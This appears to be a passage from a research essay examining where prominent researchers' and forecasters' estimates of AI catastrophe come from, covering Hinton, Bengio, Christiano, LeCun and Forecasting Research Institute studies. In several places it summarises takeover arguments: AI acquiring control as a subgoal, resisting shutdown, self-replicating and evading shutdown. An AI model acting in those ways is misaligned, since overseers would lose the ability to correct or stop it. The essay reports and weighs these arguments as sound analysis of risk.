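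Self-reports can show that some deference happens and whom people trust, but not influence that respondents haven't noticed. Anecdotes such as Sempere's come disproportionately from people with complaints. A better method would be to record several hundred members' p(doom)s every month and wait for a prominent member to announce a very different estimate without a new argument. Researchers could then compare members who had heard the announcement with similar members who hadn't. The publication of "Death with Dignity" would have been a good opportunity to do this.

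## How did well-known practitioners reach their estimates?

Several well-known practitioners have said publicly when and why they began to fear AI. Shane Legg, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Evan Hubinger all had contact with rationalists or effective altruists before giving the risk estimates they are known for. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio say that the abilities of recent AI systems changed their minds. Yann LeCun has heard the same arguments for catastrophic risk and rejects them.

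Their figures refer to very different events.

| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within about a year of human-level AI, if people build it badly |
| Christiano | 2023 | 22% | AI systems take over |
| Bengio | 2023 | About 20% | AI turns out catastrophically |
| LeCun | 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wipes people out |
| Hinton | June 2024 | Over 50%, or 10–20% after allowing for other people's views | An existential threat |
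| Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | Extinction within thirty years |
| Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Hubinger | 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years |

Only Hubinger's estimate and Hinton's second one are for extinction by a particular date. Stuart Russell, whose book influenced Bengio, is better known for an argument than for an estimate.

### Warnings from before the communities

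In a 1951 lecture, nine years before Norbert Wiener's warning about machine dominance, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer one, which would start an "intelligence explosion". He called the first such machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

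None of these three gave a probability. They had some familiarity with one another's thinking, since Good had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. The rationalists later adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, so a researcher who found it in an old paper and another who learned it from Yudkowsky may both owe it to Good.

### Legg and Christiano

In 2011, the year after Legg co-founded DeepMind, a LessWrong member emailed him a list of questions about AI risk. Legg already knew the community. He had won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spoken at the Singularity Summit. His 2008 doctoral thesis was about superintelligent machines.

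Legg was asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. He said it depended on the period, and gave "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within about a year of human-level AI. He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. People still list this range as his p(doom), sometimes dated 2025, although the answer is fifteen years old and the question was only about badly made AI.

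Legg agreed with the rationalists that AI was the greatest risk of the century, and put an engineered pathogen close behind. He was less attached to Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that rewrites its own code. He thought the people who understood a human-level system would probably be the first to make it much more capable, and that the system might improve itself after that. He didn't know how fast this would go, and thought it could be very fast or impossible. He also doubted that anyone could design a safe system before they knew how such a system would work. These differences suggest that he had not simply absorbed the community's assumptions.

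Christiano had closer ties to the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Filan (2021), introducing him on a podcast, described him as a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute who had gone into alignment research at OpenAI after a doctorate in learning theory. In his best-known estimates, published in April 2023, Christiano gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, and another 7% that those systems would stay under control but build smarter ones that later took over. He also gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI, and attributed only about half of that to a takeover.

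Christiano gave unusually strong warnings about these numbers. He said that only the 15% had much to do with his job, that he wouldn't recommend deferring even to that, and that readers should treat all the figures as having half a significant digit. On different days he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66%. Another contributor with similar figures guessed that the two sets were alike mostly because such numbers are so uninformative.

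He also disagreed with the most worried people around him. When one reader said catastrophe was at least 95% likely if governments failed to respond effectively, Christiano replied that he had very little idea how serious the takeover problem would be, and that he had so far found no persuasive argument that takeover was the strong default. He put the chance that human-built systems would take over at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. In September 2026, Axios reported his warning that if people built superintelligence "without more robust alignment", they would permanently lose control of it and most of them could then die. His 2023 estimate of 15% did not depend on that condition, so the later warning is not necessarily gloomier.

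### Amodei, Hubinger and Coxon

Amodei was advising Open Philanthropy by 2017, eight years before he gave Axios his 25% estimate. Axios also quotes a range of 10% to 25% from him but does not explain how he reached it. He has been exposed to effective altruists' arguments and has run laboratories for most of his career, so a reader cannot tell how much of the range rests on those arguments and how much on what he has seen in his work.

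Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. He gave his estimate in reply to Jacob Coxon, whose resignation posts on X accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger answered within hours that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade (TechSpot, 2026). He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

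Hubinger considered the risk from current models low. He worried about AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent, a scenario that Good described and that is central in the community where Hubinger trained. His concern about the lack of a plan draws on his own work, because he leads the team that would have to produce much of that plan.

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", a much earlier deadline than Hubinger's. His posts, as TechSpot quotes them, do not give his own p(doom), but a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), attributes Hubinger's figure of more than 10% to him.

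Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, rather than on safety. He said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. This fits the idea that worry is more common at Anthropic, which has closer ties to the communities, but it is one man's impression after only about two months there. It is unclear from his history where his own fear came from, since anyone who joined OpenAI in 2023, as he did, would have found the communities' arguments hard to avoid.

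He also claimed that executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If so, published estimates from the labs may be too low.

Other lab leaders who have long known these arguments avoid giving a number. Sam Altman said in 2025 that the risk was big enough to take seriously, and Demis Hassabis said in 2024 that it was worth researching carefully. Both remarks are consistent with a private p(doom) of either 2% or 40%.

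### Hinton's two figures

Hinton's public concern began with how soon he thought powerful AI would arrive. In a March 2023 interview, transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might take 20 or less. A few years earlier he would have answered "no way" to a forecast of five years, but he no longer completely ruled it out. Hinton answered "I do a bit" when the interviewer then asked whether he agreed with people who thought such a system could be massively dangerous.

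In the following weeks Hinton left Google and explained his fear in more detail. According to Fortune (2023), he had come to see AI as "a new and better form of intelligence", partly because systems can share what they learn almost instantly. If a thousand copies of a model are each trained on different material, they can pool the results by copying numbers between them, whereas a thousand people would have to explain what they learned in words. Hinton had spent decades designing networks that learn, so he could recognize this advantage without help from philosophers.

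The next step in Hinton's argument is closer to what rationalists and effective altruists argue. He worried that people would give AI systems the ability to create subgoals, and MIT Sloan quotes him as saying that a system would quickly realise that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". This is instrumental convergence, which Bostrom and others had been writing about for years. Hinton still uses the argument. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that a system might derive subgoals that lead it to get rid of people, even if no human wanted that. He could have worked this out himself or heard it from someone else. By 2023 the idea was common enough for a television interviewer to ask about it.

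Geoffrey Hinton has never been sure that smarter machines will lead to disaster. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he says that people may be able to keep machines benevolent once the machines are smarter than us, "But maybe not."

In June 2024, Hinton said at a question-and-answer session with METR, a group that tests AI systems, that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. He said he didn't usually give that figure because "there are other people who think it's less". Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he arrived at 10% to 20%.

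Hinton's first figure is his independent impression and the second is his all-things-considered view, in the terms that Aird recommends. If his own figure was exactly 50% and his colleagues' typical figure was 5%, he would have to give his colleagues' view about 78% of the weight to reach a weighted average of 15%. That would be a remarkable amount of deference from someone who won a Nobel prize for work on this technology.

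Hinton lowered his estimate because he deferred to people who were less worried than he was. Critics usually suspect that deference has raised practitioners' estimates, and it might raise a young researcher's by just as much if they were surrounded by rationalists in Berkeley. Correcting the published figures for deference therefore means raising some and lowering others.

Hinton's lower figure, 15%, can also mislead people who average expert opinions. LeCun once worked in Hinton's laboratory, and Hinton presumably took his views into account. Someone who averages the 15% with LeCun's near-zero figure would then count LeCun's view twice. Using Hinton's 50% avoids this.

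Alternatively, Hinton may have withheld the higher number because it would have sounded extreme, without lowering his own estimate. His mention of "everybody I know" makes deference the more natural reading, but he could have made the same public statement out of tact.

In December 2024 Hinton put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, according to The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024). When the BBC asked him in September 2026 about the figure of more than 10% within ten years, he said that 10% seemed not unreasonable, that 1% would be silly, and that nobody really knew how to work it out. A constant risk of 10% per decade adds up to 27% over thirty years, so he may have become considerably more worried even though his number barely changed. Or he may have expected much the same total danger to arrive sooner.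 He told the BBC that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

Hinton now describes the figure as a warning. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong and that this one had no basis in science. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything specific, and that people wouldn't get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). On this account, the number only needs to be high enough to justify precautions, and many different beliefs about AI would support a number that high.

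### Bengio and Russell

Bengio has written the fullest account of how he changed his mind. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of machines whose aims differ from theirs. He understood the argument intellectually but still believed that AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening.

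When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had been trying to add to neural networks. Its developers had apparently achieved this mainly with more computing power and data. He shortened his timeline from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. TIME reports that his first reaction was "visceral" and that he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

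The new systems alarmed Bengio in 2023, though the argument alone had not in 2019. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. In July 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%. The inputs he mentioned included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else that reduced the risk.

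Bengio's account shows why it is hard to separate evidence from inherited assumptions. Suppose a researcher estimates p(doom) by multiplying the chance that human-level AI arrives within twenty years by the chance of catastrophe if it does. After seeing an impressive chatbot, the researcher raises the first figure from 5% to 60% and leaves the second at 30%. The total rises from 1.5% to 18%, and the researcher can truthfully attribute the increase to the chatbot. But the 30% may have come from a book the researcher read years before. A colleague who rejected the book and puts the second figure at 0.5% would raise their total only from 0.025% to 0.3% after seeing the same chatbot.

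Bengio also had contact with people who were worried about AI, so ChatGPT alone may not explain his change of mind. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he had been interested in the subject for about a decade. To explain the change, he repeats a point Hinton made in a May 2023 talk about how quickly computers can share knowledge, and adds that human speech carries only about 39 bits a second. He also thanks the safety researchers David Krueger and Sören Mindermann, among others. Hinton's and Bengio's estimates should therefore count for less than two independent opinions, even if LessWrong had little influence on either man.

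He had strong reasons to resist the conclusion, because he had built his career and identity on the belief that AI would benefit humanity. He wrote that he would really like to be convinced that there was no need to worry, but his concern has lasted. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports his warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could threaten humanity within ten years. He has also told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going really badly would be unacceptable to him, so he has little practical need to decide between 5% and 20%.

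Russell's worry is older than both the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He ended his 1994 textbook on AI with a chapter called "What if we succeed?", according to *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*, an account of a lecture he gave in Cambridge in 2015. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute six years after the textbook.

Russell's later reasons also come from the technical side of his field. In a set of slides titled *AI*, he observes that AI, economics, statistics and control theory all assume that somebody has already specified what the system should maximise. If that objective is wrong, a machine that is extremely good at achieving it is more dangerous than an incompetent one. Russell also asks whether gorillas are glad that they created humans.

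By 2015 Russell was in regular contact with people who shared his concern. MIRI hosts the slides on its website. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn helped to found, organised the Cambridge lecture. Krakovna (2015) publicised it in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* for the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn also helped to found. These contacts could have made Russell more worried or given him a larger audience, but they cannot explain a chapter from 1994. He may well have influenced them, since students around the world learn AI from his textbook.

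### LeCun

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks. In 2019 he debated the argument for alarm with Russell in a public Facebook thread that Bengio also joined. LeCun argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals, he said, and engineers need not build it into machines. Russell answered that a machine needs no such instinct to resist being switched off, because a robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so once it is off.

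The two disagreed about a step in the argument, though both were informed about it. LeCun expects developers to find and fix dangerous designs, as they do in other kinds of engineering. This expectation lets him remain calm about the same rapid progress in AI that Hinton and Bengio saw.

His figure of less than 0.01% is no more exact than theirs. It comes from a remark in 2024 that an AI catastrophe was less likely than an asteroid wiping people out. Axios later quoted him as saying that any guess was a wild one, but that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Most people think a nuclear holocaust is far more likely than a deadly asteroid, so the second comparison would allow a much higher estimate.

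### How much weight can the histories bear?

Among these practitioners, Hubinger best fits the shared-prior explanation. He worked at MIRI and now gives a double-digit estimate based on a scenario that MIRI made well known. His career fits selection equally well, because someone already frightened of superintelligence would have had good reason to apply there. Amodei's career also fits both explanations. Without estimates from before the two men met the communities, nobody can say how much the contact changed their views. Legg and Christiano fit a strong version of the shared-prior explanation poorly, since both had years of contact and still rejected important parts of what the most worried members believed.

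Bengio's history is the best evidence that new AI systems can raise an estimate by themselves, and Hinton's also supports this. Russell, together with Turing, Wiener and Good, is the closest case of independent judgement. But these four cases support only the claim that people can reach the argument for catastrophic risk independently. They aren't evidence of whether an independent thinker would put the risk at 1% or 30%.

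The conclusion depends on which practitioners a writer picks. A writer who picked Hubinger, Yudkowsky and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo could make high estimates look like a product of one social circle. Another could pick Hinton, Bengio and Russell and make high estimates look like the view of eminent outsiders. A third could pick the software engineer Grady Booch, who puts the risk at about zero. All of these people are famous partly for what they said about AI, and journalists have more reason to interview a pioneer who regrets his life's work than a professor whose estimate stayed at 1% after he read Russell's book and tried ChatGPT.

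People are also unreliable at reporting their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. Asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position. A practitioner may likewise attribute a change of mind to GPT-4 when worried friends influenced it just as much, and a sceptic may give technical reasons for a view that suits their employer. New evidence is a more respectable reason for a view than the influence of other people, so these errors will tend to make practitioners look more independent than they are.

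Bengio recognises that cognitive biases are probably still at work in his own thinking, and he asks people on both sides to look at the emotions behind their certainty. He wrote his account within months of the events, so it is more trustworthy than a memory from years later. Legg's answers from 2011 are a better record still of what he believed, because he gave them at the time, without relying on memory. But he had already met the community by then, and he said in his answers that he did not know the number.

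## Have debate and forecasting results moved the estimates?

Practitioners' accounts of how they changed their minds depend on their memory and on what they choose to tell. A study that records estimates before and after a debate avoids both problems. The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a study in 2023, and the debate barely changed either side's estimates. In 2025 the institute checked some of its earlier forecasts and found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. Forecasters have since come to expect a somewhat larger impact from AI, but it is unclear whether their estimates of catastrophe have changed.

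### Eight weeks of argument

The institute's tournament had left AI experts and superforecasters far apart. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not absorbed the arguments for alarm, and others that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's 2023 follow-up study, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

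The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff and other effective altruists recommended the concerned experts. The study therefore cannot show how concerned experts from outside that network would have responded.

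In April and May 2023, the participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views. The sceptics also read essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

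Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The term covered human extinction and any collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Concerned, before | Concerned, after | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
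| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |
| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |

The two groups' median estimates moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean fell. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one increase that only corrected a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them.

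Even these changes owe little to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, which is the clearest sign of someone learning from an argument. Reassuring news apparently lowered estimates more than eight weeks of debate with opponents did, as one would expect if estimates respond to shared evidence, though the sample is tiny.

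A reader of the institute's summary on the EA Forum objected that its definition covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers the reader feared, because AI systems that seized power might keep some humans alive and make the economy grow enormously. The study had also asked about a less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median answer was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the looser definition narrowed the gap but left it large.

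People seldom abandon their positions in adversarial collaborations on other subjects either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said when asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to count as either.

### Why did the gap remain?

The organisers considered four explanations for the groups' disagreement. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different events by 2030, expected different events in the longer run, or had different views of the world that went beyond AI.

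The study found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagreed because they misunderstood each other. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side said for itself. The concerned group, for example, could explain why the sceptics thought many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. But a commenter on the EA Forum noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out one of the concerned group's main arguments, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The two sides started from different defaults, survival for the sceptics and extinction for the concerned group, and people can understand each other's defaults without giving up their own.

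To test whether the groups disagreed about the near future, participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of catastrophe. Participants then forecast 33 of the most promising, nearly all about events by 2030. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and what their p(doom) would be if it happened.

The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair of participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

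| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(doom) now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake saw a 15% chance that testers would find the abilities, and Yael saw a 31.5% chance. The organisers combined these into about 22%. The expected gap in 2030 is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. That is roughly one point, or 5%, smaller than today's gap.

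If the tests found the dangerous abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael would widen, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. The expected gap shrinks only because the tests will probably find nothing, which would reassure Yael a little. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance that the tests would find these abilities.

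Probability theory also limits how far sceptics can expect to move. Someone with a p(doom) of 0.1% can consistently expect at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or above, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already contributes the full 0.1%. A small expected change therefore doesn't prove that a sceptic is closed-minded. The organisers may also have missed better questions, and they did not ask what people would think if several surprising events happened together.

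### Disagreement about when, and about what counts as evidence

The groups were much closer on the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

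| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

These medians are for separate answers, so they don't have to add up. One sceptic said "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and many sceptics evidently expected serious trouble from AI, but later. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected robotics to lag behind, some important jobs to still need people, and companies and governments to adopt AI slowly or choose not to use it.

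The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

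The sceptics distrusted theory even when it was reassuring. Participants considered a future in which, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem agreed on a solution in principle. That agreement would cut the concerned group's median estimate from 25% to 2%, but leave the sceptics' at 0.1%. The sceptics had another reason to ignore the solution, because a panel chosen by the concerned group would have judged whether it counted.

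On the EA Forum, one commenter asked whether the concerned participants trusted long arguments on every subject or only on AI, which would look like special pleading. Another defended them, saying that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue for it, while someone who expects continuity can just point to history. The reply was that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when people have no alternative to them, and that failing to persuade proven forecasters is a bad sign.

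The institute has proposed testing whether the difference appears in debates about other subjects and whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately. Rationalists and effective altruists could be teaching their members a general willingness to follow long arguments, but people who already have it could equally be drawn to communities that enjoy such arguments.

### Whose change of mind would matter?

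Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their estimates had halved.

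If three of those researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%. If the superforecasters reached 5%, the median sceptic would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about the researchers said the answer would not affect them at all. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The concerned group would give some weight to the superforecasters, though much less than to the alignment researchers.

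These questions were highly informative only compared with the others. The organisers scored each one as a percentage of the information a participant would gain from learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The question about superforecasters scored about 1% for the median sceptic, and the question about alignment researchers scored about 2% for the median concerned participant.

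Rosenberg and colleagues offer two explanations. People might conform, changing their estimates in deference to their social or intellectual peers. Or they might learn from their peers, reasoning that if people they trust have changed their minds, important new information must have come to light. The organisers consider learning more likely, but they did not design the study to separate the two.

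The size of the predicted change slightly supports learning as the explanation. Someone who only wanted to follow researchers in halving their estimates would go from 25% to about 12%. The predicted fall to 6% suggests that the participants saw such a change as a sign of real progress on alignment. However, they spent only about ten minutes on the question, and some may have imagined the researchers cutting their estimates by much more than half.

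Learning from peers is reasonable, but it still produces correlated errors. Conformity is worse because it can spread an estimate even when nobody has learned anything new. Both problems could affect superforecasters as well as alignment researchers. To distinguish learning from conformity, researchers could show participants their peers' new estimates, then ask some to answer anonymously and others in front of those peers. Only the second group would have much to gain by conforming.

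### How did the short-range forecasts turn out?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best secondary-school students. In 2022 the experts expected an AI to win gold in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. The table gives the probabilities both groups had assigned to the actual results on the Olympiad and three standard tests of language models.

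| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, the results probably favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor much nearer to two to four than to the 65 or so that comes from multiplying the four ratios. Multiplying them would be right only if the results were independent, and the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four.

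The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. A general tendency to expect fast technical progress would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology.

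These differences largely cancelled out, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Forecasts on such questions are weak evidence of who understands a fast-changing technology.

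Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a different survey, of 421 forecasters recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
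| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

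The worried forecasters underestimated AI's skill at computer security and its revenue, but overestimated its skill at repairing software and the public's concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, which it did. This mix suggests that they didn't share a habit of exaggerating AI, since most of their errors should then have been overestimates. Those who expected AI to be able to do every job by 2030 were no more accurate on the five tests than those who expected it later. The survey had no comparison group of unworried forecasters, so it cannot show that worry makes people more accurate.

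### Have forecasters changed their minds since?

Repeated surveys of the same people are better for detecting changes of mind. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that, for this reason, the institute's LEAP panel may help distinguish real changes in estimates from noise. In spring 2026 the panel repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

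According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The gap between the two groups roughly halved because the superforecasters' average rose more. The public's average hardly changed. About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level.

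The panel also gave dates for AGI, though the institute published no earlier answers to compare them with. It defined AGI as an affordable system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Experts and superforecasters both saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the superforecasters, previously the more cautious group, gave a median date of 2047, and the experts gave 2050. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

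Expecting AI to have a greater impact does not necessarily mean expecting a worse one. Almost 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. The repeated question was not about catastrophe, so the answers cannot show whether panellists who came to expect a greater impact also raised their p(doom).

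Large surveys of AI researchers weakly suggest that timelines and risk estimates can move separately. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median forecast for when AI will match humans at every task moved from 2061, in a study published in 2018, to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Yet the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. Different people answered each time, and many may have chosen 5% as a convenient small number.

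### From capabilities to catastrophe

People who predicted fast AI progress can argue that their record also supports their fears about AI. They often reached both conclusions by extending trends and taking theoretical arguments seriously. If that method predicted capabilities well, it deserves more trust when applied to danger. Faster progress also leaves less time to solve the alignment problem.

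This argument should matter to sceptics whose estimates are low because they expected dangerous AI to arrive late. One sceptic in the 2023 study said the risk would look substantially different over the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. If progress now seems likely to bring dangerous AI before 2100, this sceptic has a reason to assign some of that later risk to this century.

The opposing argument is that accurate forecasts of AI capabilities don't test whether those capabilities would lead to disaster. A system can win a mathematics medal without seeking power, and people may be able to stop a system that does seek it. Both groups in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI this century, but their estimates of the probability that it would cause a catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

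The participants had said in advance that many advances in AI would change their estimates little. If AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030, the concerned group's median would be 20%, compared with about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' would be 0.12% rather than 0.10%. The participants also disagreed about whether explosive economic growth would be a bad sign. If growth exceeded 15% in a single year by 2070, ten said their p(doom) would rise, eight said it would fall and four said it would stay the same. Some saw such growth as proof that people could control powerful AI, and others as proof that dangerous AI was near.

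A hypothetical forecaster, Ines, illustrates how much a good forecasting record on capabilities can shift someone's views. She divides her credence among three views, two predicting fast AI progress and one predicting slow progress. AI then improves quickly, which was 2.5 times as probable under either fast-progress view as under the slow-progress view. This ratio is roughly the experts' average advantage over the superforecasters on the four AI questions.

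| View | p(doom) on this view | Ines's credence before | Ines's credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast and AI is hard to control | 25% | 10% | 14% |
| Progress is fast but AI is manageable | 0.1% | 40% | 57% |
| Progress is slow | 0.1% | 50% | 29% |

Ines's p(doom) rises from 2.6% to 3.7%. If she had never considered that progress might be fast but manageable, and had given that 40% to slow progress instead, the same evidence would have raised her p(doom) to 5.5%. More evidence of fast progress would keep raising it towards 25%. When she considers all three views, such evidence alone can't raise it above about 5%, because "manageable" remains four times as likely as "hard to control".

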